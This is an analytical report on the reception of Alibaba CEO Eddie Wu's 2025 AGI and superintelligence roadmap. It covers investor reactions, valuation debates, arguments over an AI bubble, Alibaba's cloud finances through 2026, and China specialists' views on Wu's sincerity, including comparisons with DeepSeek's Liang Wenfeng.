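# How Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu's 2025 statements on AGI and superintelligence were received

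## What Wu said about AGI and superintelligence in 2025

In February 2025 Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), chief executive of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, told investors that the company's first goal in AI was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general cognitive ability at about the human level. In September he presented a three-stage roadmap to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses humans and keeps improving itself. Heads of large Chinese technology companies had rarely talked in public about AI surpassing humans. Investors, China specialists and people concerned with AI risk debated different aspects of his statements.

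Alibaba is best known for its shopping sites, Taobao and Tmall. It also owns China's largest cloud business, which rents out computing power from its data centres and offers Qwen, a family of AI models, many of which developers can download free. Wu runs both the group and the cloud division. He is one of the company's founders, known as the Eighteen Arhats after disciples of the Buddha. He speaks in public so seldom that his nickname is "Alibaba's most mysterious Arhat", according to Afra's guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*. He and the chairman, Joe Tsai, took charge in 2023, after a government clampdown on the company, and shifted its investment towards e-commerce and AI, according to Fortune's *Alibaba surges as comeback for Jack Ma's empire takes hold*.

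Wu had already expressed some of this ambition in 2024. At that year's Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event in Hangzhou, he argued that the promise of generative AI lay more in "taking over the digital world and transforming the physical one" than in one or two new phone apps. The remark appears in KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025).

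### The earnings call of 20 February

Wu's prepared remarks to investors did not mention AGI. In the text Alibaba (2025) published, he named three areas for investment over the next three years: computing infrastructure, AI models and the applications built on them, and the use of AI in Alibaba's existing businesses. AGI came up only when Alicia Yap, an analyst at Citigroup, asked for a capital expenditure budget for the next three years (spending on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and servers) and some idea of how it would affect profits. She had noticed that quarterly capital expenditure had almost doubled to 31 billion yuan.

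Wu began his reply with the reasons for spending so much. "Our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI," he said through an interpreter, according to StatementDog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. He argued that every AI application seen so far, from search to content creation, had come from extending what models could do, and said Alibaba intended to keep extending it.

Wu based the commercial reason on a standard for AGI, a system that can "replace or achieve 80% of human capabilities", and on an estimate that wages for mental and physical work make up around half of world GDP. AGI could therefore influence, or even replace, half of the world's output. Alibaba (2025), in its own account of the call, quoted him as adding that AI would then "very likely become the world's largest industry".

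The arithmetic is loose. A machine that could do 80 per cent of what people can do would not necessarily take over all paid work. The wages that customers save would not necessarily become revenue for the machine's sellers either, since competition could let customers keep most of the saving. At best the figure is an upper limit on the size of the market. Wu cited no study for the 80 per cent and gave no year by which AGI might arrive.

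Wu was more specific about how Alibaba already makes money from AI. Alex Yao of JPMorgan asked about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap, freely available models had startled investors a month earlier. He wanted to know whether free models had shifted profit from the models themselves to the computing power they run on. Wu answered that the differences between vendors' models were narrowing, as were those between open and closed models, and that all of them need a cloud to run on. He compared AI to electricity and Alibaba's cloud to the grid that carries it. He expected the cloud to generate 95 per cent of all tokens, the small units of text or other data that models produce as output. He admitted that future business models were "not necessarily clear to anybody today".

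Together, the two answers describe a hedged strategy in which Alibaba would pursue AGI with its own models, but its data centres would earn money even if another company reached it first.

Wu said that spending on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years would exceed that of the past decade, at a roughly even annual rate, but management gave no total in yuan that day. Four days later, on 24 February, Alibaba (2025) announced a plan to invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure, and Alibaba (2025) filed the same sum with the Hong Kong stock exchange. Wu had listed research on models as a separate area, with no amount attached, so it would be a mistake to read the 380 billion as a budget for building AGI, although Alibaba's announcement mentioned the two together. The announcement also changed Wu's "primary objective" to a "primary long-term objective",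 a slightly easier message for shareholders.

### The keynote of 24 September

Seven months later, at the 2025 Apsara Conference, Wu set a more distant goal. Two English versions of the speech circulate. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has a long transcript, and Afra's column has a condensed one that omits, among other passages, a forecast about the number of cloud platforms and a promise of further spending.

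Wu defined AGI as "an intelligent system with human-like general cognitive abilities" and said that achieving it now appeared inevitable. The Chinese wording is at least as firm. In *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*, published on the news site Huanqiu, 李 (2025) reports that Wu called AGI a certainty and only a starting point. Wu placed artificial superintelligence (ASI) beyond AGI and defined it as a system that surpasses human cognition and is capable of "self-iteration and evolution". A system that outperformed people at everything but could not develop itself further would not fully meet this definition.

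In September, Wu said AGI would free people from 80 per cent of routine work, leaving them to create and explore. In February, he had used the same figure for the share of human capabilities a system must match to count as AGI. He no longer mentioned replacing wages in September. He said ASI would produce "super scientists" and "full-stack super engineers" able to make progress on medicine, new materials, clean energy, climate change and interstellar travel.

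Wu justified his confidence by citing AI's progress over the previous three years, from the level of a high-school student to that of a PhD, and its gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He added that token use was doubling every two or three months and that the world had invested over $400 billion in AI in a year and would invest more than $4 trillion over the next five. These figures describe the pace of AI's development and the money behind it, but they do not directly address whether a model can improve itself, which the last part of the roadmap depends on.

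Wu called the first stage of his roadmap the emergence of intelligence, or learning from humans. The internet had digitized nearly all of humanity's written knowledge, and large models trained on it learned to converse, grasp what a person wants and reason through several steps.

Wu placed the present in the next stage, autonomous action, or "assisting humans". In this stage, a person sets a goal, and AI programs known as agents break it into parts and carry them out, using software and sometimes physical devices. Wu conceded that current agents mostly handled short, standardised tasks. He thought the ability to write code would let them take on longer ones, because an agent that can program can make whatever tool it lacks. He called better coding a necessary step towards AGI, which implies that AGI still lay ahead, either within this stage or at its end. He also predicted that agents and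 robots might one day outnumber people. As they spread, they would connect AI to most real-world activity and the data it produces, which would help make the following stage possible.

Wu called the last stage self-iteration, or surpassing humans, and set two conditions for it. One is access to raw data. He argued that AI had advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and coding because people invented those fields and everything there is to know about them is in text. In other fields, models are trained mostly on information that people have already summarised. His example was the head of a car company who plans next year's model using user surveys and rounds of internal discussion. An AI given the same surveys would also be working from second-hand material. Wu said that an AI with access to all the vehicle's underlying data could design a far better car than human teams could through countless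 discussions. He compared this to the change in self-driving, where engineers replaced hand-written rules with systems that learn directly from sensor readings.

The example illustrates the idea but offers little evidence for it. Vehicle data may show how people brake, charge and park. It is less clear that the data shows what they would like but have never been offered, which the surveys are partly meant to find out. Wu cited no trial in which a design system with such access had outperformed a human team.

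The other condition is self-learning. Models would build their own training infrastructure, improve the flow of data into it and upgrade their own network architecture. They would also keep learning while in use, adjusting slightly with each interaction. After countless such cycles, an early form of ASI would emerge. Wu called this point the "singularity", after which technology would advance faster than people could imagine.

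This condition combines two mechanisms. One is a model redesigning its successor, which is close to what others call recursive self-improvement and could in principle happen mostly inside a data centre, with code and experiments alone. The other is a model learning from every interaction, which needs a great many users and devices. Wu treated them as one process and tied both to physical data, so in his account reaching ASI requires wide deployment. That is a substantive position on how AI develops, and also the one under which a cloud company has most to contribute. Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, Zhou Jingren, was more guarded about how near any of this was. According to 李, Zhou counted obtaining raw data, memory across different kinds of media and autonomous feedback among the problems still to solve before self-iteration.

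KrASIA noted that Wu's scheme resembles an earlier Google DeepMind framework, which grades AI by levels and ends at "superhuman". Wu gave more attention to how a system would reach the top level, and he tied progress through the levels to a line of products.

### From superintelligence to Alibaba's products

After discussing ASI, Wu made two judgments about what it would mean for the computer industry. The first was that large models are the next operating system. In this comparison, natural language replaces programming languages, agents replace software, and the model's context serves as memory. Anyone who could describe a need could have a program made for it, so the number of potential developers would rise from tens of millions to hundreds of millions. Wu argued for giving Qwen away on this basis, because Alibaba wanted it to be the "Android" of the AI era, the system that everybody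 else builds on.

Wu's second judgment was that a "super AI cloud" is the next computer. If each person eventually has dozens or hundreds of agents working around the clock, running them would require millions of processors working together with networks, storage and a great deal of energy. Wu said there may be only five or six platforms in the world able to provide this. Alibaba intended to be one of them. He also extended February's comparison, saying that AI would replace energy as the most important commodity and that "tokens are the electricity of the future".

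This commercial argument depends very little on ASI. Agents that write software and run all day belong to the second stage, and they would increase demand for computing power even if self-iteration never happened. Wu nevertheless presented the building programme as preparation for superintelligence, saying that investment on this scale would help to "welcome the era of ASI".

Wu gave no date for that era. The only distant year in the speech is 2032, by which he expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy as in 2022. A reader who sees that year next to the phrase about welcoming ASI could easily mistake it for a deadline.

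Alibaba had announced the 380 billion yuan in February, before Wu mentioned it on stage in September. The speech added a promise of "more to follow". zhangxinyue (2025), reporting for the business site TMTPost that day, described a pledge to go beyond the 380 billion already committed, and TechNode (2025) likewise reported additional funds without giving an amount. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares still rose more than 9 per cent during the day.

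Towards the end, Wu asked how humans and superintelligence would live together. He answered that Alibaba was optimistic, and he spoke of collaboration and productivity but said almost nothing about danger. He said programmers could already give an instruction in the evening and find a working system in the morning, and that in time each person might have the equivalent of 100 graphics processors working for them.

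### The Wuzhen speech of 7 November

Wu returned to the three stages six weeks later at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. In the edited English transcript in TMTPost's *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025), the outline is the same but the labels have changed. The second stage, which Wu had called "autonomous action" in September, became the transition towards AGI, and he said that the industry stood "at its very beginning". The news summary above the transcript describes AGI as "a present reality", which goes well beyond what Wu claimed.

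The larger change was in tone. At Wuzhen, Wu said that surpassing humans "remains far in the future". This did not contradict his September speech in Hangzhou, which gave no date, but he had said there that the path to ASI was becoming clearer, and anyone who heard only that speech could have expected ASI soon. He opened the Wuzhen speech with the "Artificial Intelligence+" plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued in August. The plan aims at a new stage of "smart" economic and social development by 2035, a goal Wu called within reach. He spent much of the remaining time on access to technology for the elderly, children and people with disabilities, and on the small developers who use ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing open models. He closed by promising to help build an "open, collaborative, secure, and inclusive" future, but did not say what would make it secure.

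## Investors, analysts and the argument over a bubble

Investors reacted first to Wu's statements. On 20 February 2025, the day he named AGI as Alibaba's first goal, the company's shares rose as much as 11 per cent in New York. On 24 September, the day he presented the roadmap, they rose up to 9.7 per cent in Hong Kong and closed 8.2 per cent higher in New York, at about $176, their highest since 2021.

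Neither rise shows what investors thought about AGI or ASI, because they had other news to act on both times. In February, Wu's remark came on the same morning as strong quarterly results. In September, Wu promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan already announced, and Alibaba presented a new model, Qwen3-Max, and a partnership with the American chipmaker Nvidia on software for robots and driverless cars. Luz Ding, in a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives, attributed the September rise to the spending plan and did not mention superintelligence. Ding also noted that two Chinese makers of chip-manufacturing equipment rose, ACM Research (Shanghai) by 15 per cent and Naura by 10 per cent. Those gains are easier to explain by expected hardware orders than by a belief in self-improving AI.

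The shares had also been climbing for weeks. Yu reported in *Alibaba’s AI ambitions make it top-performing China tech stock* that they were up 50 per cent in September and that mainland Chinese investors had bought a net HK$61 billion of them that month. Two days before Wu spoke, two funds run by Cathie Wood's ARK Investment Management disclosed their first positions in Alibaba in four years.

### Why analysts raised their valuations

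Most of the optimists based their case on cloud computing. Wood thought China's consumer economy was weak and Alibaba's shopping business was under pressure from competitors, but liked its cloud business and language models. Jian Shi Cortesi, a fund manager at GAM, told Yu that the shares had been cheap for years and that AI had given investors a reason to buy. Xin-Yao Ng of Aberdeen Investments called Alibaba the closest Chinese parallel to the big American cloud companies. Morgan Stanley's analysts, who attended the Apsara Conference, called Alibaba "the best AI enabler in China". Even after the rally, the shares cost about 20 times expected earnings, compared with nearly 25 for Amazon and more than 30 for Microsoft.

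Vey-Sern Ling of the Swiss bank Union Bancaire Privée said that companies invest more only when they can see the returns more clearly, so a bigger budget indicates strong demand. This is reasonable for a company that expands in step with its orders, but less convincing in a race, where a company may also spend because its rivals do.

In a note after the September announcements, the research firm Morningstar raised its estimate of the fair value of Alibaba's shares by 49 per cent to $267, which implies an earlier figure of about $179. Its analysts assumed that capital expenditure would average 15 per cent of revenue over three years. They expected this spending to raise cloud revenue over the coming decade by an average of 11 per cent above their previous forecast, and adjusted operating profit by 12 per cent.

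A 12 per cent rise in profit does not by itself explain a 49 per cent rise in valuation. Morningstar also raised its assumptions for the years after its detailed forecast ends, because it expected demand for AI to last. It cut the holding discount, which it deducts from the value of Alibaba's stakes in other companies, from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. It justified the cut by citing Alibaba's sales of non-core stakes, higher dividends and share buybacks, none of which depends on AI. Morningstar gave no breakdown, but much of the increase must have come from its assumptions about the distant future and its confidence that Alibaba would treat shareholders well.

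Robert Lea and Jasmine Lyu of Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, disagreed, writing in a comment published with Ding's report that the enlarged plan was unlikely to produce a meaningful financial return. In the June quarter of 2025, Alibaba's capital expenditure had more than tripled to 38.6 billion yuan, and its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) had swung to an outflow of $2.6 billion. They expected AI to improve investor sentiment more than Alibaba's earnings, and thought Tencent, which used AI mainly to improve its own services, was more likely to succeed.

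Some traders were also betting against the shares. Short interest in Alibaba's American shares, the proportion that traders have borrowed and sold in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, jumped that week to 6.8 per cent, the highest in over five years. Some short sellers are only hedging other positions, so the figure is a sign of growing caution but doesn't measure how many people believed in a bubble.

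### Tsai's warning and Wu's denial

In March 2025, a month after Alibaba announced its 380 billion yuan plan, its chairman, Joe Tsai, said he saw the beginnings of a bubble in data centres that developers were building before they had customers.

Wu said on Alibaba's 25 November earnings call that an AI bubble was unlikely over the next three years, according to a transcript published by MarketBeat (2025). He argued that demand exceeded what Alibaba could supply and that even old chips were running at full capacity.

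Tsai and Wu were both considering whether customers exist for the computing power. Their views are compatible, because Tsai was worried about builders without customers, while Wu was describing a company with more customers than it could serve.

Wu's evidence is good against the fear that Alibaba's machines are standing idle, but much weaker as evidence that they will pay for themselves. An old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost, because its owner has already paid for it. A new chip also has to earn back its purchase price over several years, at whatever rates customers will pay once competitors have finished their own data centres. Full use in November 2025 does not show what those rates will be.

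American export controls also contributed to the shortage by keeping most of Nvidia's AI chips out of China, so Chinese companies had to make heavier use of the chips they already had. The shortage makes Alibaba's existing hardware more valuable, but it is poor evidence about the return on future purchases.

The results Alibaba published on the day of the call support both sides. Cloud revenue had grown 34 per cent in a year, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba’s Investments in AI and Comprehensive Consumption Underpin Solid Q2 Results* (2025). Free cash flow was minus 21.8 billion yuan for the quarter, and capital expenditure on AI and cloud came to about 120 billion yuan over four quarters.

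AI was only partly responsible for the outflow. Alibaba was also subsidising orders heavily in a price war over food delivery and instant retail (the rapid delivery of groceries and other goods). The e-commerce group's adjusted operating profit, which gives some idea of the cost, was 11.3 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2025 and 38.9 billion a year later, when delivery losses had shrunk, according to 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). The difference, 27.5 billion, is larger than the outflow. The comparison is crude, since these profits are before tax and other parts of the business also changed. Still, without the delivery war Alibaba could probably have paid for most or all of its data-centre spending in the September 2025 quarter from its own operations.

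Morningstar also attributed the weak quarter to delivery losses and heavier spending on models and AI applications. Adjusted profit had fallen 78 per cent from the previous quarter, a worse result than its analysts expected. They cut their profit forecasts for the fiscal years 2026 to 2028 by 5 to 7 per cent, but largely kept their longer-term estimates and still considered the shares cheap.

### Idle data centres and scarce chips

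One reported figure puts the use of China's AI data centres at only 32 per cent. The shortage Wu described could still exist, because that figure is an average across many owners and many kinds of equipment. Training a large model takes thousands of advanced processors working closely together, which a small centre with older or mixed chips cannot provide, however empty it is. A remote centre may respond too slowly for an app whose users expect an immediate answer. Customers can therefore be waiting for one company's best chips while another company's machines sit unused.

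People also measure chip use in different ways. A cloud company may count a chip as fully used once a customer has rented it. An engineer may count only the share of the chip's computing capacity that is at work, which is usually well below 100 per cent even on a busy machine. Wu's "full capacity" and the 32 per cent figure are comparable only if both use the same definition.

The low average fits Tsai's warning about building without customers. The idle machines could also hurt Alibaba. If better software let developers run their models on them, they would compete with Alibaba's own capacity and push prices down.

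### The record to November 2026

Over the next year, cloud revenue grew faster than at the time of Wu's speech, and quarterly spending rose well above its 2025 level. Alibaba Group's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026) let readers compare the same two quarters in successive years.

| Quarter | Cloud revenue growth on a year earlier | Capital expenditure (billion yuan) | Free cash flow (billion yuan) |
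|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 26% | 38.6 | −18.8 |
| September 2025 | 34% | 31.5 | −21.8 |
| June 2026 | 45% | 67.7 | −44.7 |
| September 2026 | 53% | 50.5 | −34.5 |

The growth rates are not perfectly comparable, because Alibaba combined its cloud division with its chip company, T-Head, in 2026. But outside demand was clearly strong. Sales to customers other than Alibaba's own businesses grew 40 per cent in the March quarter of 2026 (Alibaba Group, 2026) and 64 per cent in the September quarter.

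Alibaba's capital expenditure was 118 billion yuan in two quarters of 2026, about as much as it had spent on AI and cloud in the four quarters before Wu denied there was a bubble. That was nearly double the average pace implied by the original three-year plan. It was 22 per cent of revenue, above the 15 per cent Morningstar had assumed.

E-commerce profits had recovered by September 2026, but Alibaba still had a cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan in the quarter. The company attributed the deterioration mainly to cloud infrastructure, so delivery subsidies no longer explain the outflow. Smaller delivery losses and advance payments from cloud customers partly offset it. The advance payments are better evidence for Wu's position than heavy chip use is, because those customers have committed money to future use.

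Net profit is a poor guide to how the investment is going. It fell 75 per cent in the June quarter of 2026. *Alibaba quarterly profit drops 75% as AI investment spending grows* (Chan, 2026) linked the fall to AI spending, while JPMorgan analysts pointed to other causes, including an unusually high tax rate, lower investment gains and a €550 million European Union fine (研外之意, *把 677 亿押进算力、回购按下暂停键，阿里赌一场三年回本*). On the day of the results, the shares fell more than 5 per cent at one point but closed 1.3 per cent up. Net profit more than tripled in the following quarter, but only because Alibaba's stakes in other companies had gained value. Excluding such items, profit rose 92 per cent to 19.9 billion yuan, about a quarter less than analysts had expected.

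Alibaba's cloud segment made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan in the September quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. The division that develops Qwen and its apps lost 10.5 billion, three times its loss a year earlier (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Together, the two went from a profit of roughly 0.6 billion yuan to a loss of 1.7 billion. Renting out computing power has become a good business for Alibaba, as the optimists expected, but Lea and Lyu doubted that the AI effort as a whole would earn a return, and so far it has not.

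Wu said in August 2026 that Alibaba could recover its investment in AI computing within three years. To recover the 118 billion yuan spent in those two quarters, the new machines would have to bring in about 39 billion a year after running costs. That is more than the whole cloud segment's adjusted profit, which is currently about 35 billion a year. The comparison does not refute Wu's claim, because the segment's profit is calculated after depreciation, the annual charge for ageing equipment, and the segment therefore generates more cash than it reports as profit.

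By 19 November 2026, Alibaba's shares had fallen back to roughly their price at the beginning of 2025, before Wu had told investors about AGI. They closed that day at $83.31 in New York, down about 43 per cent since the start of 2026, less than half their price on the day of the roadmap speech and less than a third of Morningstar's $267.

One reason for the fall was a rule the US Commerce Department announced on 16 November, which would require data centres anywhere in the world to get a licence for advanced AI chips if they might supply computing power to companies in China or other restricted countries. But the fall had begun earlier. By 19 November the Hong Kong shares had dropped for ten trading days in a row, according to *알리바바, 미국 AI 칩 규제 강화 속 10일 연속 하락* (황, 2026). Other Chinese technology shares were falling too, and Alibaba's income from merchants on Taobao and Tmall had barely grown.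 Neither the slump nor the earlier rally was therefore a judgment on superintelligence.

Alibaba had also become less generous to shareholders, which undermines Morningstar's case for a smaller holding discount. In August it sold about HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI. It bought back only $221 million of shares in the September quarter, and the average number of shares was 3.1 per cent higher than a year earlier.

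Bank analysts have mostly continued to support the long-term plan. Mizuho raised its price target from $200 to $205 on the day of the November results, saying the American rule meant a delay but didn't change the reasons for owning the shares. It thought scarce computing power might even support Alibaba's prices and margins. Alicia Yap of Citigroup, whose question had prompted Wu's AGI remark in February 2025, cut her target to $160 because valuations across the industry had fallen, according to 中财网's *花旗下调阿里巴巴目标价 此前公司预计明年云服务营收增速将有所放缓* (2026). She and her colleagues still saw Alibaba's long-term AI ambitions as unchanged, and her lower target was nearly twice the market price.

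A chip shortage can keep every machine busy and still hold back Alibaba's growth, which makes scarcity a questionable reason for confidence. Wu told investors in November 2026 that computing power was still in short supply. On the same call he lowered his expectations, forecasting cloud growth of 30 to 45 per cent for the following year and a return to 50 per cent or more in 2028.

Wu also said that Alibaba might have to reduce its spending plans and its goal, announced two months earlier, of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, according to 财新网's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026). He kept the target of more than $100 billion in outside cloud revenue by 2030. To reach it, revenue would have to grow by around 30 per cent a year even from the cloud segment's current total, which includes sales within Alibaba.

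Wu expects T-Head to supply most of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027, and says Alibaba already uses T-Head chips to train the next Qwen model, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Accounts of the call differ on when spending will peak. Yicai Global reported that Alibaba was moving past its period of heaviest investment. 饶 and 凤凰网 reported that this period would be 2027 and the first half of 2028, which fits better with Wu's forecast that the group's cash flow will turn positive only in the second half of 2028. Wu ruled out a bubble for the three years to November 2028, a period that will be almost over before investors can see whether the spending has begun to pay for itself.

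## Whether China specialists thought Wu meant it

Alibaba's shareholders could profit from Wu's plan whether or not he believed in superintelligence. His sincerity mattered more to people who study Chinese technology, because it affects what they think Chinese companies are trying to build. Most of those who commented thought he was making a sales pitch, but they did not conclude that he was insincere.

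### A break with years of caution

Afra Wang (2025), in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, the longer original of the ChinaTalk column, wrote that the speech was the first time a major Chinese technology company had "seriously evangelized" superintelligence. Wang described a "faith gap" in China, where people constantly use the term AGI without believing in it. Heads of big Chinese companies prefer phrases such as "empowering thousands of industries" and treat technology as a tool, while many in Silicon Valley talk about it as a force with a direction of its own.

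Politics had made Chinese executives even more careful. After Jack Ma, Alibaba's best-known founder, criticised China's regulators in a 2020 speech, the authorities stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. They later fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion. Wang Xing, head of the delivery company Meituan, attracted scrutiny for posting a Tang dynasty poem that some readers took as criticism of the state. Afra thinks many founders became afraid to say the wrong thing in public, and that the mood changed only with DeepSeek's success.

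This history explains why the speech sounded unusual, but it is less useful for judging what Wu believed. Bold talk had probably become less dangerous by September 2025, so his willingness to speak this way is weaker evidence of conviction than it would have been when the risk was greater. In All-In's *Joe Tsai on US-China Rivalry, AI’s Future, Owning the Nets/Liberty*, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, called the regulatory environment more predictable and said the company knew where the "red lines" were. The interview dates from about September 2025, since Tsai mentioned that the government had launched its "AI+" policy a few weeks before.

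Afra also did not think Chinese industry as a whole had come to believe in superintelligence. During five weeks in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing that August and September, Afra found AI "everywhere, but also nowhere real". One company was selling an ordinary-looking air conditioner as a "DeepSeek AI" model. A "smart mirror" at a government-led business accelerator checked whether visitors had put on their sunscreen evenly. A professor at a vast, half-empty AI campus in Shanghai called it "just real estate". Afra compared Wu to a beginner playing an American technology prophet, and thought it significant that Wu had tried. Afra's point is about how Chinese executives talk, so it could be true even if Wu had doubts.

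### Belief and sales

Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, wrote in his introduction to Afra's column that Wu seemed sincere to him too, but he thought that appealing to investors was probably the bigger motive. The valuations of Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle had shown that investors would put money into companies with a great deal to gain from AI. Alibaba had one of the two Chinese labs that Schneider considered at the frontier, so its leaders had a strong financial incentive to present it as the Chinese company that believed in AGI most.

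Wu's talk of superintelligence gave shareholders a reason to accept his spending plan and to expect more spending, though he hardly needed it to please the market, which welcomed the plan.

Irene Zhang, an editor at ChinaTalk, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace focused more on Alibaba's business. In NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, Zhang described Wu's vision as "directly based on Alibaba's business model" and called the company's strategy and its views on AGI "symbiotic". Sheehan found the goal notable but said that "in reality, they're selling cloud services". Their view is consistent with the roadmap, which relies on wide deployment.

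The two readings are compatible because Schneider's remark was about Wu's sincerity, while Zhang and Sheehan were describing what Alibaba gains from his statements. An executive who expects AGI to run on rented computing power has a good reason to build data centres, and needing to fill them is in turn a good reason to find AGI convincing. A cloud executive who believed the whole roadmap would probably have given much the same speech to an audience of cloud customers.

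Better evidence would come from decisions in which the two aims conflict. Alibaba has a limited number of advanced chips, and it cannot rent out the ones it uses for long-term research. A believer would also keep funding research after investors lost interest. Alibaba has done this up to a point, by funding the loss-making division that develops Qwen while its shares fell. But that division also runs consumer apps, so its losses do not show how much Alibaba spends on pursuing AGI.

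### Whether Alibaba was the first

NBC News described Alibaba as the first established Chinese technology giant to explicitly invoke AGI and ASI, but it was not the first to invoke AGI. Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, had discussed AGI at a conference in Paris in May 2024, although he thought it was more than ten years away. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had set up a research programme called Seed Edge in January 2025 to work towards AGI. Wu had named AGI as Alibaba's first goal seven months before the speech.

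The claim is more plausible for ASI, but confirming it would require searching years of speeches by executives at Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent. Afra told NBC News, more cautiously, that the ASI narrative was "definitely something new, especially among the biggest tech companies in China", which can be true even if another executive had used the term in passing.

Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was more concerned with some Western commentators' broader claim that America was pursuing AGI while China was interested only in applications. She called this "wrong" and said that some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had long been interested in AGI and superintelligence. Among companies, she added, the interest was mainly at smaller ones such as DeepSeek. CSET had earlier examined Chinese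 work on more general forms of AI in *China's Advanced AI Research*.

The Communist Party's Politburo had also called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI, in April 2023. The phrase can equally mean "general-purpose AI", so its use in an official document does not prove that the leadership wants a machine as capable as a person. Wu avoided this ambiguity by defining both AGI and ASI on stage.

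### Wu and Liang Wenfeng

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had committed himself to AGI well before Wu did. "We're going to do AGI," he said in an interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023). He said his reason was curiosity. He suspected that human thought might be a language process, in which case human-like AI could emerge from language models, and he wanted to find out. He said he probably could not find a commercial reason, because basic research earns so little. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for the work and already owned about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

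In a second interview, from July 2024, Liang said that "providing cloud services isn't our main goal" and that the main goal was AGI, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He thought AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. He had no short-term plans to raise money and said his problem was export bans on advanced chips, not a lack of funds.

By 2026 Liang was raising money too. DeepSeek's first outside funding round brought in more than 50 billion yuan, according to the Chinese outlet Guiji Guancha Pro (2026). Liang supplied 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion and a state AI fund 1 billion. In July a transcript of his four-hour meeting with investors began to circulate. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg had not verified it when it published *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause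 after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). Fan and Li reported that Liang had suspended the next round. Their sources said he did so partly out of frustration at online reports of his remarks, which suggests that at least some of the remarks were genuine.

If the Chinese transcript is accurate, Liang still put AGI first and regarded sales to consumers and businesses as by-products. But he also said that if technical progress stopped, selling access to DeepSeek's models could support a listed company (The Low Down, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, 2026). Data centres are a similar fallback in Wu's strategy.

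Wu and Liang disagree about how large a share of the economy an AI company can hope for. Wu told investors that AGI might influence or replace half of the world's output. Liang suggested that AI might eventually account for 10 or 20 per cent of GDP. He also considered competition, which Wu left out of his estimate, and argued that a company aiming to keep 5 per cent for itself would lose to one content with 1 per cent.

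Liang and Wu also put the steps to superintelligence in a different order. Liang expects models first to learn continually, as a new employee learns a job over a couple of months, and then to develop their own successors. Useful robots would come last, designed largely by AI. In Wu's roadmap, models need data from the physical world before they can improve themselves. Nobody has shown who is right, but each man's route begins with what his company does best. Liang runs a research lab, and Wu runs a cloud whose customers produce physical data. This is good evidence for Zhang's view that Alibaba's business shaped the roadmap, though it also suggests that DeepSeek's business shaped Liang's ideas.

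Liang has risked far more of his own money than Wu, who is mostly spending Alibaba's. For that reason, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* found Liang's conviction hard to doubt. But his investment is an imperfect test of conviction, since Fan and Li reported that his fortune more than doubled to $36 billion after the funding round. Guiji Guancha Pro instead attributed Liang's focus on AGI to his freedom from the older businesses and habits of China's internet companies, a freedom Wu does not have.

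In 2023 Liang proposed a test to tell believers in AI from speculators. Believers, he said, were there before the excitement and would be there after it, and were more likely to buy chips in bulk or sign long contracts for them. Alibaba passes easily, but a cloud company has to buy chips in bulk for its customers anyway. The test reveals more about a hedge fund, which by Liang's account needed only a few chips for its trading.

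### What Wu's colleagues expected

Near the end of the All-In interview, one of the hosts asked Tsai whether people in China feared AGI. Tsai mentioned that Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, was predicting it in five to ten years, and said, "I think AGI is probably twenty years from now." He reasoned that to be "general", AI would have to apply principles to situations that were new to it. His answer was offhand, so it may not be a considered forecast.

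Wu gave no date for AGI, so he and Tsai did not contradict each other. But on Tsai's timetable, the chips Alibaba is buying now will be obsolete long before AGI arrives, and the 380 billion yuan plan has to pay for itself through ordinary cloud and AI services. Tsai also told All-In that Alibaba had two core businesses, e-commerce and cloud computing, and that the cloud business had "an AI element in it". He thought whoever adopted AI faster would win, whether or not they had the strongest model.

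Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Qwen, told the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026 that a Chinese company had a less than 20 per cent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributed the estimate to the speakers collectively and said one of them called even this "highly optimistic". Tang Jie, founder of the AI company Zhipu, thought the gap might be widening, because American labs keep many of their models private. But Yao Shunyu of Tencent said the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese.

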